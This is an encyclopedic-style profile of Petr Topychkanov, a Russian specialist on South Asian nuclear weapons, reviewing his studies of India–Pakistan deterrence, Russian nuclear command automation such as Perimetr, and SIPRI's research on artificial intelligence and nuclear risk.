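# Petr Topychkanov, specialist on South Asia and nuclear weapons

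## Who is Petr Topychkanov, and how was he trained?

Petr Topychkanov (born 1981) is a Russian historian of South Asia who became a specialist on nuclear weapons and arms control. He spent eleven years at the Carnegie Moscow Center, a think tank, and for most of that time also worked at IMEMO, a research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. In 2018 he joined the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where he wrote and edited studies of how artificial intelligence (AI) in military systems might affect the risk of nuclear war. He now works in Moscow again and remains affiliated with SIPRI. Some English-language publications spell his first name Pyotr.

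Topychkanov has degrees in history and area studies. He came to AI through his work on India and Pakistan, which he had studied since he was an undergraduate. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Topychkanov (2020) argued that AI was not a marginal subject in South Asia, though he conceded that it could look like one in a region whose main worries are conventional and nuclear forces and cross-border terrorism. He cited a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva by K. N. Singh, India's minister of state for external affairs, which India's foreign ministry printed in January 1988. Singh warned that new sensors and "fifth generation computers" were changing how states watch and target one another, and that "the command and control systems stand in danger of becoming increasingly automated".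 One speech is weak evidence of a long-standing concern, but Indian diplomats were evidently raising the problem well before the current wave of machine learning.

Topychkanov noted that most writing on AI and nuclear weapons dealt with the countries most advanced in military AI, such as the United States and China. Researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoided discussing how their own countries might use nuclear weapons or suffer a nuclear accident, because such work can seem to expose weaknesses. These gaps plausibly left an opening for an outsider who knew the region.

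### Education, languages and teaching

Topychkanov received a BA in South Asian studies from the Institute of Practical Oriental Studies in 2003. He continued at Moscow State University's Institute of Asian and African Studies, where he received an MA in 2006 and a doctorate in history in 2009. The Carnegie Endowment's *Petr Topychkanov*, the fullest biography published by his employers, lists all three degrees but gives a year only for the doctorate.

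Topychkanov's doctorate was reportedly on the status of religious minorities in South Asia from the second half of the twentieth century to the beginning of the twenty-first, using India and Pakistan as cases. The Russian title, which goes back to an entry in the Russian State Library's digital catalogue, literally refers to the "formation" of that status. None of his employers' biographies mentions the topic. The comparison was a natural one for a historian because the partition of British India in 1947 created two states along religious lines, and they have been at odds ever since over the place of Muslims in India and of Hindus and others in Pakistan.

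According to the author's note to *South Asian Outlook*, on the website Gateway to Russia, Topychkanov worked in 2002–2003 for the Moscow Patriarchate's Department for External Church Relations, which handles the Russian Orthodox Church's relations with other churches and with states. He reportedly then served for a year in a tank division of the Russian army before starting his master's degree.

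Topychkanov learned his second field, nuclear weapons, on the job while the university was still training him in his first. He joined the Carnegie Moscow Center's Nonproliferation Program in 2006, the year of his MA, and co-authored a collective volume on nuclear proliferation in 2009, the year of his doctorate. He held a Presidential Scholarship as a doctoral student in 2007–2008 and a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship in 2010–2011. The Stanton Foundation, an American charity, funds the fellowship to bring younger scholars into the study of nuclear security. The Carnegie Endowment does not name the institution where he held it.

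His biographies differ on which languages he knows. The Carnegie Moscow Center's *Petr Topychkanov* lists English, Russian and Urdu. The Carnegie Endowment, its parent organisation, adds Hindi on its main site. Hindi and Urdu use different scripts, but a speaker of one can largely follow the other, so the discrepancy may only reflect how someone filled in a form. Nobody states how well he speaks or reads any of these languages. Hindi and Urdu matter most for his subject because they give access to newspapers and political debate in India and Pakistan that specialists who read only English miss.

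He started teaching in 2005, before he had his master's degree, at the college where he had taken his BA. The Carnegie Endowment lists four Moscow institutions in all:

- the Institute of Practical Oriental Studies, 2005–2011
- the Institute of Asian and African Studies at Moscow State University, 2006–2009
- St. Tikhon's Orthodox University of Humanities, 2006–2011
- Stroganov Moscow State University of Arts and Industry, 2009–2013

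His courses covered the religion, society and modern history of South Asian countries. So he was still teaching as an area specialist in 2013, when he had already spent seven years at a nuclear policy programme.

He has no degree in computing, engineering or physics, unlike some of the contributors he later edited. In the 2020 SIPRI volume, these included Kritika Roy, who had an engineering degree in electronics and communication, and Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired rear admiral who had won a gold medal in physics and spent more than 34 years in the Indian Navy's armament inspection service. They wrote about weapon systems and research programmes. Topychkanov wrote the introduction, the conclusions and a chapter on strategic stability, meaning the conditions under which nuclear rivals feel safe enough not to strike first. As a historian, he can judge how governments in Delhi and Islamabad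 are likely to interpret each other's moves. But he has to rely on others to know what an algorithm can do in a radar or a missile, and his claims about AI should be read with that in mind.

### Posts since 2006

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2017 | Carnegie Moscow Center | Fellow, Nonproliferation Program |
| 2009–2018 | IMEMO | Senior researcher, Center for International Security |
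| 2018 to at least spring 2021 | SIPRI | Senior researcher, Nuclear Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-proliferation Programme |
| By 2024, to the present | SIPRI | Associate senior researcher, Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme |
| By 2024, to the present | IMEMO | Senior researcher; head of section in one undated listing |
| By 2024, to the present | Moscow State University | Assistant professor, School of World Politics |

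The Carnegie Moscow Center was the Russian branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank based in Washington. The Russian government forced it to close in April 2022, five years after Topychkanov left. When he arrived in 2006, Rose Gottemoeller and the Russian arms control scholar Alexei Arbatov co-chaired the center's Nonproliferation Program. Gottemoeller later negotiated the New START arms treaty for the United States.

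In 2009, Topychkanov joined IMEMO's Center for International Security, and in 2014 he joined the center's Information Security Problems Group. IMEMO is the Russian abbreviation for the Institute of World Economy and International Relations, where the Academy of Sciences does its research on foreign policy and the world economy. IMEMO is named after Yevgeny Primakov, a former director who later became Russia's foreign minister and prime minister.

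SIPRI dates from 1966 and studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. It uses published material, not secret intelligence, and is best known for its yearbook of data on military spending and weapons.

These three institutions were closely connected. Arbatov, who co-chaired the programme at Carnegie, was also a chief editor at IMEMO. *Russia* (Arbatov, Oznobishchev and colleagues, 2022) is the institute's own supplement to the Russian edition of the SIPRI yearbook. SIPRI's governing board in April 2020 included Vladimir Baranovsky, a senior IMEMO scholar, and Jessica Tuchman Mathews, a former president of the Carnegie Endowment. After moving to Stockholm, Topychkanov was still among people who knew his previous employers well.

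Topychkanov stopped working full-time at SIPRI at some point between spring 2021 and 2024. No biography gives the date, and SIPRI has given no reason for the change. He was a senior researcher there in April 2020 and still had that title in the notes to an undated podcast episode, *Has the Spread of Nuclear Weapons Added to Global Stability?* The episode seems to date from around spring 2021, because its notes call *South Asia's Nuclear Challenges*, which SIPRI published in April 2021, his latest report, and mention that Britain had "recently" made its nuclear policy more ambiguous, which it did in March 2021. By 2024 SIPRI was describing him as a senior researcher at IMEMO and as a SIPRI associate, a title that institutes of this kind usually give to outside scholars.

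The dates of his time at IMEMO are also unclear. The Carnegie Endowment lists him there "since 2009" with no end date, because it stopped updating his profile after he left Carnegie in 2017. SIPRI wrote in 2020 that he had been at IMEMO "prior to joining SIPRI", which implies a break in 2018. If he did leave, there is no record of when he returned. His current rank is also uncertain. The Russian International Affairs Council's undated *Authors* list calls him head of IMEMO's Section for New Challenges in South and Southeast Asia. SIPRI lists him as a senior researcher, as does *Topychkanov, Petr V*, his entry in the expert directory of the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on nonproliferation. A code at the foot of that entry suggests it dates from May 2025. A promotion within IMEMO would explain the difference.

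Other profiles are out of date. The European Leadership Network's *Petr Topychkanov* still lists him at the Carnegie Moscow Center, which no longer exists. The Carnegie Endowment gives only a starting year for several lesser affiliations: the editorial board of the Moscow journal *Nuclear Club* and a programme on strategic stability at the Georgia Institute of Technology (both from 2009), the Russian International Affairs Council, as an expert (2014), and the York Centre for Asian Research in Toronto (2015). He held these in 2017, but it is unclear whether he still holds them all.

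### The terms of his field

Nonproliferation, one of four terms that recur in his job titles and publications, is the effort to stop nuclear weapons, and the means to make them, from spreading to more states or groups. Its main legal instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states. India and Pakistan never signed it, and both have since built nuclear weapons. The usual aim of nonproliferation has already failed there, so the practical question for a specialist on the two countries is how to keep the weapons from being fired.

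Much of the answer depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If a state keeps all its missiles at a few known sites, an enemy could hope to destroy them in a surprise attack. In a crisis, the state's leaders therefore feel pressure to fire before they lose the chance, and the enemy, knowing this, has its own reason to hurry. Missiles on a submarine that no one can find remove much of this pressure, because they will survive whatever happens on land and their owner can wait. India and Pakistan have both been working on sea-based nuclear weapons. Any technology that makes hidden forces easier to find, including AI, could bring the pressure back.

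Strategic stability exists when nuclear-armed states trust that no adversary can disable their deterrent. Scholars also use the term more narrowly to mean first-strike stability, in which neither side has a reason to strike first or expects the other to. Topychkanov thought this narrower, cold-war sense might still fit South Asia, and that the broader concepts scholars had developed since the cold war had limited application there. He also reported an Indian objection that a two-sided model of "South Asian" stability describes Pakistan's position better than India's, because Pakistan plans its nuclear forces around India, while India has to deter China as well.

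Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps such as hotlines, test notifications and data exchanges that make rivals' behaviour easier to interpret. They do not have to limit any weapon, so they are easier to agree on than arms control treaties. India and Pakistan, for example, exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January under an agreement not to attack them. A government that has received notice of a missile test is less likely to mistake it for an attack. Topychkanov considered transparency one of the core CBMs, and he judged that China, India and Pakistan lacked both transparency and reliable channels for talking to one another.

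## What did he study at the Carnegie Moscow Center and IMEMO?

Most of Topychkanov's research before 2018 dealt with how India and Pakistan might avoid a nuclear war that neither government wants. He wrote his first long paper on the subject, *Nuclear Weapons and Strategic Security in South Asia* (2011), as a Stanton fellow at the Carnegie Moscow Center. He travelled to both countries for it in October 2010 and drew on conversations with officials, diplomats, journalists and think-tank researchers, as well as published figures on budgets, forces and warheads. He names few of the people he spoke to, so readers cannot check what he attributes to "some Pakistani experts".

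Many specialists in India and Pakistan told Topychkanov that nuclear weapons had served their purpose, because neither side had used them. He accepted this only in a narrow sense. The weapons had not prevented the Kargil war of 1999, which the two countries fought a year after their nuclear tests, and researchers at Indian think tanks believed that every terrorist attack linked to Pakistan made nuclear war a little more likely. He also doubted that the two countries could deter each other reliably. They had similar numbers of warheads but planned to use them in different ways, and in 2010 India's economy was about nine times the size of Pakistan's and its military budget nearly seven times as large.

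He then compared the region with the Soviet–American rivalry. Leaders in Delhi and Islamabad understood, as those in Moscow and Washington had, that a nuclear war would ruin both sides. But India and Pakistan had not agreed to limit their arsenals, and none of their confidence-building agreements provided for verification. He also found their doctrines unclear. India promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but it had no assured second-strike capability, and many experts doubted that it would keep its promise. Pakistan promised only a "minimum" deterrent, and it would not say how large that was because the size depended on what India built.

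Topychkanov concluded that the region was "rather unstable", and that the danger came from accidents and escalation rather than a planned attack. Both countries kept their warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft. This made theft by terrorists unlikely, and meant that either side would need from a couple of hours to several weeks to prepare to retaliate. He recommended clearer doctrines, mutual restraint and verification. These are standard proposals, and he said little about why either government would now accept them.

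### Missile defence

India was also developing interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. Topychkanov's *India's Prospects in the Area of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) opens with a scenario by the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa, which the Indian embassy in Moscow had published in 2008. In the scenario, terrorists attack India's parliament, India invades Pakistan, and Pakistan fires four nuclear missiles at Delhi. Indian interceptors destroy all of them, and India then wipes out Pakistan.

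Topychkanov thought the first part realistic, since the crises of 2001–2002 and 2008 had also begun with terrorist attacks in India. But he pointed out that even in this story the shield saves one city and does not prevent a nuclear catastrophe. In 2012 he found it hard to regard the system as real. India was short of money and technology, and its experts disagreed about whether the project was worth the cost. But Pakistan and China could not be sure that it would fail and were likely to spend more on missiles to be safe, so India could face larger arsenals without a working shield.

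Balraj Nagal took the opposite view. In *India and Ballistic Missile Defense* (2016), he called a limited system vital to India's effort to maintain strategic stability. The disagreement depends partly on whose behaviour one is predicting. A system that stops a few missiles may protect Indian leaders from a small or unauthorised launch, giving them less reason to hurry. But a Pakistani planner has to assume that India would also use it after an Indian first strike, when Pakistan had only a few missiles left to fire. Topychkanov gave more weight to the Pakistani reaction.

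He returned to missile defence twice with co-authors. In *Development of «Regional» Missile Potentials and Anti-Missile Systems*, Oznobishchev and Topychkanov (2012) linked the spread of regional missile forces to the demand for defences against them. He and Natalia Romashkina wrote a chapter on the programmes of India, Israel, Japan and South Korea for a Carnegie Endowment book on missile defence (2013).

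### Why India and Pakistan had no arms control

In October 2012 IMEMO held a conference on whether India and Pakistan could be drawn into limits on nuclear arms. Topychkanov wrote one of the five chapters in the resulting volume, Arbatov, Sultan and colleagues' *Prospects of Engaging India and Pakistan in Nuclear Arms Limitations* (2012). He saw six obstacles. Three of them concerned India's position:

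- India did not regard Pakistan as an equal, and a treaty with equal limits would imply that it was.
- India's weapons were also meant to deter China, so a ceiling shared with Pakistan would weaken it against Beijing.
- Any data that India gave Pakistan about its forces might reach China.

Pakistan wanted more nuclear strength than India to make up for its weaker conventional forces. Both countries were still building up their arsenals and wanted no limits on them, and each feared that the other would cheat.

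The volume's Indian and Pakistani contributors described the problem differently. A. Sultan, writing on Pakistan's approach, listed offers that Pakistan had made since 1974, including a nuclear-weapon-free zone, mutual inspections and a regional test ban, and blamed their failure largely on India. These offers are hard, though perhaps not impossible, to reconcile with Topychkanov's claim that Pakistan was seeking nuclear superiority. Pakistan's most comprehensive offer, a "strategic restraint regime", tied nuclear limits to a balance of conventional forces, which would have removed its main reason for wanting more warheads. Sheel Kant Sharma, an Indian ambassador, replied in effect that the two-country format was wrong. India would discuss nuclear arms control only in multilateral talks under the United Nations, and Indian strategists saw little point in talks that excluded China.

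Topychkanov's chapter also describes how a war might start by mistake. He estimated that Pakistan had about 360 missiles but barely enough nuclear warheads for 100 of them. All of its missile types could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so India could not tell which kind was coming. This mattered less in peacetime, because neither side kept its nuclear forces on alert, and by the time those forces were ready it would be clear which kind had landed. In a crisis, with forces already on alert, one side could answer a conventional missile with a nuclear one. Pakistan was also developing the Nasr, a missile with a range of only 60 kilometres, and Topychkanov presumed it planned to use nuclear weapons against invading Indian troops, even on Pakistani soil. For the last point he cited a Pakistani official who had spoken to him anonymously in Islamabad.

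Topychkanov (2013) wrote that the two governments knew the lessons of the cold war "very well", and he did not think they needed lectures from older nuclear powers. He also wrote that they were unusual as states but not as nuclear-armed states. If so, they should also be able to bargain under hostile conditions, as the Soviet Union and the United States did.

Topychkanov wrote *Moving Beyond the India-Pakistan Nuclear Standoff* (2014) with his senior colleague Alexei Arbatov and Dyakov, and each signed his own sections. Arbatov proposed an equal ceiling on India's and Pakistan's land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, modelled on the 1987 Soviet–American treaty that had banned such missiles altogether. Aircraft, sea-based missiles and intercontinental missiles would stay outside the limits so that India could still balance China. His case rested on the rough equality of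 the two arsenals, but Topychkanov's section suggests that this equality might not last. Pakistan reportedly had to import missile components from China and North Korea, while India had a developed arms industry and was preparing for two opponents. Topychkanov expected an "ever-increasing imbalance" that might push Pakistan towards asymmetric responses. If he was right, there was little time left to agree a treaty based on parity, and India could most easily pull ahead in the weapons that Arbatov left unlimited.

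### Russia, the West and the nonproliferation regime

Topychkanov wanted outside powers to bring India and Pakistan closer to the nonproliferation regime without rewarding them for building nuclear weapons. In 2011 he used the 2008 nuclear agreement between the United States and India as a test case. India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and agreed to open the civilian ones to international inspectors. In return it regained access to foreign reactors and fuel. American negotiators also wanted India to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and to stop making material for bombs, but they got neither. Topychkanov judged that both the Bush and Obama administrations failed to link nuclear trade to nonproliferation.

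Sultan objected that Pakistan had been offered nothing similar and that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. Topychkanov agreed that the regime should not discriminate between the two countries. But he also wanted all nuclear cooperation to depend on the recipient accepting the Non-Proliferation Treaty's commitments, which India had just shown it could avoid. It is unclear what he thought would make India change its mind.

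In 2014, he and Vladimir Moskalenko of the Institute of Oriental Studies in Moscow published *Russia and Pakistan: Shared Challenges and Common Opportunities*, which the Carnegie Endowment lists among his papers. Moskalenko had advised him on the 2011 study, and they had already written together about Pakistan's nuclear programme for IMEMO's supplement to the SIPRI yearbook.

In a radio comment, *Nuclear Five in Washington Discuss Nonproliferation* (2012), he also said that nonproliferation would succeed only if the established nuclear powers, above all the United States and Russia, kept their promises to disarm. Disarmament became much less likely after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Topychkanov's *Nonproliferation Requires More Cooperation Between Russia and the West* (2016) gives four reasons why the confrontation was dangerous. The two largest nuclear powers had stopped disarming together,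 which might encourage other countries to arm. They were accusing each other of breaking the 1987 missile treaty, which made their promises less credible. Their militaries and intelligence services had lost channels through which they could detect smuggling or secret programmes, and their leaders' threats set a bad example.

The loss of channels is the most convincing of these, because it removes a practical means of catching proliferators. The others depend on governments elsewhere following the example of Moscow and Washington, and he named no country that had done so. He admitted that cooperation had continued in the hardest cases. Russia and the United States had removed Syria's chemical weapons, reached the nuclear deal with Iran and, that same month, agreed on tougher sanctions against North Korea. He argued that agreement on these cases did not mean the wider effort would work as usual,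 because the confrontation was creating conditions for new threats and leaving both sides few ways to spot or stop them.

He looked for historical support in *US–Soviet/Russian Dialogue on the Nuclear Weapons Programme of India* (2018), an essay for an Indian journal. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, Moscow and Washington agreed on how to respond despite the cold war. After the 1998 tests, he argued, mistrust made joint action "almost impossible", although both still opposed proliferation. That claim is too strong if it covers diplomacy, because both countries voted for the Security Council resolution condemning the tests. It is more plausible if it refers to sustained pressure on India. His later *Interaction on Nuclear Nonproliferation in South Asia* (2025) gave a milder account, which included successes as well as failures and a permanent channel through which the two powers exchanged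 views on the Indian and Pakistani programmes.

### Entanglement

His work from this period closest to his later subject is the Russian chapter of *Entanglement*, which is about Russia and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment published the report in November 2017, and James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist in its Washington office, edited it. Topychkanov wrote the chapter with Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general at IMEMO. They did not sign separate sections, so its arguments cannot be credited to Topychkanov alone. Tong Zhao and Li Bin wrote a Chinese chapter. Arbatov presented the Russian view at the accompanying Washington event, *Non-nuclear Weapons and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2017).

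Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces, or of their support systems, so that a conventional attack can threaten nuclear weapons. In 2012 Topychkanov worried about one example, Pakistan's dual-capable missiles, though he did not use the word. The 2017 chapter covers a much wider range of cases and disagrees with the mainstream view in Moscow. According to the chapter, strategists there assumed that leaders would escalate only on purpose.

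Suppose Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Eastern Europe. NATO fires cruise missiles at Russian airfields and naval bases to destroy ordinary aircraft and ships. Russia keeps its nuclear-armed bombers and submarines at the same bases, mainly to save money, and NATO unintentionally hits some of them. Russian leaders have long feared that the United States might try to destroy their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, and they could mistake the losses for the start of such an attempt. They might then use a few nuclear weapons to make the Americans stop. The three authors thought it quite possible that the United States would respond with a massive strike instead.

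The war could also escalate in space. Each side would have good reason to attack the other's communications satellites, which guide conventional forces but also carry orders to nuclear submarines and bombers. Some of these satellites share high orbits with early-warning satellites, which watch for missile launches, and a few of the early-warning satellites could be destroyed by accident. Russia had only two working early-warning satellites of its new type at the time. It also relied heavily on missiles in fixed silos, which it would have to launch before they were hit. Losing the satellites could lead Moscow to begin the launch procedure, though it would normally wait for ground radars to confirm an attack or to be destroyed.

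Hypersonic gliders could remove even that safeguard. A rocket releases a glider, which flies to its target at great speed but much lower than a ballistic missile. Ground radars can confirm a ballistic attack ten to fifteen minutes before impact, but they might detect a glider only three or four minutes before. Russia would have to decide how to respond on satellite evidence alone, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

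The chapter is most persuasive where its authors test Russia's fears against numbers. They cite a Russian calculation that an attacker would need 14 very accurate cruise missiles to be 95 per cent certain of destroying one silo, or 35 if the missiles were slightly less accurate. At the higher figure, destroying a single missile field with about 90 silos would take 3,150 missiles, half the Tomahawks the United States was expected to have by 2020. So a conventional attack could not disarm Russia. The danger is that Russian leaders believe it might, or at least plan as if it could. The evidence on how they would respond is weaker, because the idea of a limited nuclear strike on the United States comes from articles by experts close to the defence ministry, not from official doctrine.

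Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov wanted treaties to reduce these risks, including limits on long-range gliders and a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons. Acton supported studying such agreements but considered their prospects "bleak". He thought each government should start on its own by taking accidental escalation into account when it buys weapons and plans for war.

The Russian chapter has one paragraph on cyberattacks. It said that secrecy made it impossible to be specific, and that the systems for commanding nuclear forces were "in all probability" safe because they were isolated. It expressed more concern about the radio links to early-warning satellites, which an attacker could block or use to create a false alarm, but considered terrorists or rogue states more likely to do this than a great power. Zhao and Li were considerably more worried about cyberattacks, a difference Acton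 found hard to explain. They argued that if China found an intruder in its nuclear command network, even one who was only spying, it could become more willing to escalate.

Autonomous systems hardly appear in the Russian chapter, and AI is not part of its argument. The chapter mentions that a glider might steer itself to a moving target and that Russia was building a "fully automatic" command system for its air and space defences, but it does not discuss what could go wrong if a machine made the decisions. Zhao and Li came closer to the subject when they discussed underwater drones that could follow Chinese submarines. The Russian chapter prepared Topychkanov to write about AI mainly because it dealt with false alarms, short warning times and leaders who assume the worst. He still had to work out how AI would affect these problems.

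## How did AI enter his work at SIPRI, and what has he done since?

Topychkanov began working on AI after he moved to Stockholm in 2018, when SIPRI was starting a two-year project on machine learning, autonomy and strategic stability. Machine-learning software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input. SIPRI had published a book on AI and arms control in 1987, but the advances in machine learning since about 2010 gave it reason to return to the subject. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, paid for the project.

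SIPRI held workshops in Stockholm (May 2018), Beijing (September 2018) and Colombo (February 2019), followed by one in New York for all the regions together. It wanted to bring AI specialists together with people who worked on nuclear weapons, and to hear how each region saw the problem. The regional workshops led to three volumes of essays, each edited by a SIPRI researcher. Vincent Boulanin edited the first, on Europe, Russia and the United States (May 2019), and Topychkanov wrote a chapter for it. Lora Saalman edited the second, on East Asia (October 2019), and Topychkanov edited the third, on South Asia (April 2020). He also co-wrote the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), with Boulanin, Saalman and two others.

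### Autonomy in Russian nuclear forces

Topychkanov's 2019 chapter, "Autonomy in Russian Nuclear Forces", is about his own country rather than South Asia. He argued that Moscow had used automation widely in its nuclear forces but had never let it replace the "human in the loop", a person who has to approve what the machine does. The chapter is mostly history and does not discuss machine learning.

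Soviet engineers first needed computers for missile defence. A warhead arrives too quickly for people to work out its path from raw radar signals, so computers had to filter out noise, compare observations and calculate where it was heading. Topychkanov cites a Russian estimate that between the 1950s and the early 1970s the Soviet Union spent more on developing missile defence and early warning than on its missile and space programmes combined. A 1972 treaty with the United States limited each side's missile defences, so Moscow could put more money into early warning, offensive weapons, and nuclear command and control (the equipment and procedures leaders use to direct nuclear forces).

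Soviet leaders planned to fire as soon as they learned that American missiles were on their way. Their warning network raised many false alarms. It collected data automatically, leaving its operators little time to analyse an alert and almost none to check it. In September 1983 the Oko satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, trusted his instinct and reported the alert as a false alarm. Topychkanov's account of the incident is not quite consistent. He writes in the main text that Petrov had no chance to double-check the data, but in a box beside it he writes that Petrov's team compared the alert with other intelligence and could not settle the matter.

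Much of the chapter deals with Perimetr, a command system that the Soviet government ordered in 1974 and brought into service in 1985. Its purpose is to start a mass retaliation if a first strike has killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Western writers usually call it "Dead Hand", a name Topychkanov avoided because he found no support for it in open Russian sources. He described how it works:

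1. A person activates Perimetr, or it activates itself when sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space confirm a nuclear attack.
2. It asks the General Staff for a yes or no, and the General Staff puts the question to the president if he is alive and within reach.
3. If no answer comes, it asks the "nuclear briefcase" that links the leadership to the missile forces.
4. If there is still no answer, it tries any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles.
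5. If nobody replies, it starts the retaliation.

Authorised commanders can see every change in Perimetr's status and cancel it at any stage. Topychkanov concluded that the human in the loop "remains the basis for Perimetr", although the system also allows fully automated operation.

These two claims are hard to reconcile. A person controls the outcome as long as somebody answers, but Perimetr was designed for a situation in which nobody does, and it then proceeds without an answer. Page Stoutland, who wrote the chapter on American forces in the same volume, described Dead Hand as a system that would, under certain conditions, launch missiles without a human in the loop. Topychkanov's description is more useful because it shows how many chances people have to intervene first, but it does not contradict Stoutland's on the last step.

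Topychkanov also found it hard to imagine Perimetr starting up by mistake, because its sensors would first have to confirm a nuclear attack. He did not say what the sensors measure, but his view is plausible if they detect explosions, which are harder to misidentify than the exhaust of a distant rocket.

It is unclear from open sources whether Perimetr ever worked as Topychkanov described. He reported that, according to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a 2001 book edited by Pavel Podvig, the full system never went into operation and existed only as a set of rockets for transmitting launch orders. He also reported the view of Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had served in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff and said in 2009 that the system was fully operational and that Russia was continuously upgrading it. Yarynich's account conflicts with the chapter's chronology, in which Russia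 froze the system in 1995 and a commander confirmed only in 2011 that it was working again. Russian officials have never explained why they revived it. Much of the evidence comes from press interviews with serving and retired officers, who have an interest in making retaliation sound certain.

The chapter ends with a forecast. In November 2018 Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that Perimetr would lose its value if the United States left the 1987 missile treaty and put missiles in Europe, because too few Russian weapons might survive a first strike. Topychkanov supported this with figures. The Soviet Union had 39,197 warheads in 1985, and Russia had about 6,850 in 2018, of which 1,420 were deployed. He wrote that too few would survive for a mass retaliation, but he did not estimate how many. The *Entanglement* chapter included such an estimate for conventional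 missiles, but an attack that also used nuclear and cyber weapons would be much harder to model. Even so, a few dozen surviving warheads could destroy as many cities, which may be all that deterrence requires.

Topychkanov expected Russian leaders to consider striking first with a small number of nuclear weapons if they came to share Esin's fear. People would have to plan such a strike carefully and keep revising the plan, so Perimetr would matter less. But Russia might want new weapons for limited use, and some of these could be autonomous. His example was Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead or surveillance equipment. In theory, a crew supervises it throughout its mission through a trailing antenna. Topychkanov doubted that Russia could guarantee this supervision in combat without losing contact with the drone or revealing its position. He therefore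 thought autonomy might shift from early warning and retaliation to the weapons themselves, though he stressed that Russia's posture was still defensive.

### A second account of Russian forces

Dmitry Stefanovich, a research fellow at IMEMO's Center for International Security, returned to the subject a year later in the volume that Topychkanov edited. He wrote much more about AI as engineers now understand it, and distinguished software that helps commanders decide from software that steers a weapon. His examples include a 2015 proposal to automate supplies for mobile missile units and a neural network, tested in 2018 on non-military equipment, that predicts how much longer a machine will last. AI could also pick out targets in images or make a decoy fly like a real warhead. A hypersonic glider may need AI because the hot gas around it interferes with radio signals and makes remote control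 unreliable. Many of these are research projects or possibilities, so the chapter is better evidence of what Russia was studying than of what it had in service.

The two men agreed that people still made the decisions in Perimetr, though Stefanovich added that a fully automatic launch was technically feasible and that parts of it might already be in place. They drew different conclusions from the same interview with Esin. Topychkanov thought that American missiles in Europe could push Russia towards striking first, which would make Perimetr less important. Stefanovich thought that Russia might respond by authorizing Perimetr in advance to launch. A government that fears losing its missiles could plan to use them earlier, make retaliation more automatic, or try to do both. Neither man had evidence of which response the Russian leadership preferred.

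Stefanovich also pointed out, as Topychkanov had not, that a commander may keep the final decision and still depend entirely on a machine for the facts. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who contributed to the 2019 volume, had made a similar point about Petrov: an officer who has seen a system succeed many times may stop questioning it. In his chapter, Topychkanov establishes that Russian procedures leave a place for human judgement, at least while someone is alive to exercise it, but he says little about how good that judgement would be.

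### The final report

Boulanin, Saalman, Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson wrote the June 2020 report without identifying who wrote which part. It examines AI and military modernisation in eight nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. It has no separate section on Israel.

Boulanin and colleagues were certain that machine learning and autonomy would affect nuclear forces, from early warning to the delivery of weapons. When and how each state would adopt them was much less clear, because governments had published little. The five authors expected adoption to be "slow and steady" and its effects to depend on which states benefited. If a strong country used AI to improve its nuclear forces, a weaker rival might fear losing its ability to retaliate. If the weaker country benefited, the two could become more equally vulnerable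 and the balance between them more stable.

They also thought AI could do harm before anyone deployed it. A government might see a rival investing in AI, even for non-nuclear purposes, conclude that its own deterrent would soon be at risk, and make its forces quicker to fire. Topychkanov had made a similar argument about India's missile defence in 2012. AI makes the problem worse because outsiders can count interceptors more easily than they can judge software.

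A system could also fail, or someone could misuse it, in a way that turned a crisis into a nuclear war. But the authors found it hard to see AI alone causing nuclear use. Political tension, poor communication and badly signalled intentions would matter at least as much. They recommended four measures:

- helping officials, companies and civil society to understand the risks realistically
- transparency and confidence-building measures on military AI
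- joint work on AI's safety problems and on its possible uses in arms control
- agreed limits on AI in nuclear forces

The four measures are listed roughly from easiest to hardest. A government can begin the first on its own, but the last requires rivals to trust one another about systems they keep secret. The authors acknowledged that conditions for arms control talks had "worsened dramatically" and presented the measures as a pragmatic response.

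In SIPRI's press release, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Topychkanov said it was important not to "overestimate the danger that AI poses", but that people must not "underestimate the risk of doing nothing" either. He added that the discussion was still new and speculative, but that governments could already start looking for solutions. His wording is closer to the report than the press release's headline is. The headline presents the added risk as a fact, while the report says it was too early to know the net effect.

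### Back to South Asia

After the AI project, Topychkanov and Saalman worked on a broader study of nuclear risk in South Asia, which the German foreign ministry funded. For *South Asia's Nuclear Challenges* (2021), they interviewed 119 experts from India, Pakistan, China, Russia and the United States between May and August 2020. All of them, including 33 Indians, received the same questionnaire and answered in writing or by video call. Topychkanov and Saalman relied partly on their own contacts and reported the answers without checking or correcting them, so the study shows only what the experts believed.

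Experts in both China and India assumed that the two governments meant the same thing by their promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and regarded a nuclear war between them as unthinkable. Saalman and Topychkanov warned that this assumption might keep things calm for a while but lead each side to misread the other later. Several of the Indian experts gave some support to this worry by pointing to exceptions in India's promise and ambiguities in China's. At least five Indian nuclear experts ruled out nuclear escalation anywhere in the region and said that many of the scenarios came from Western war games.

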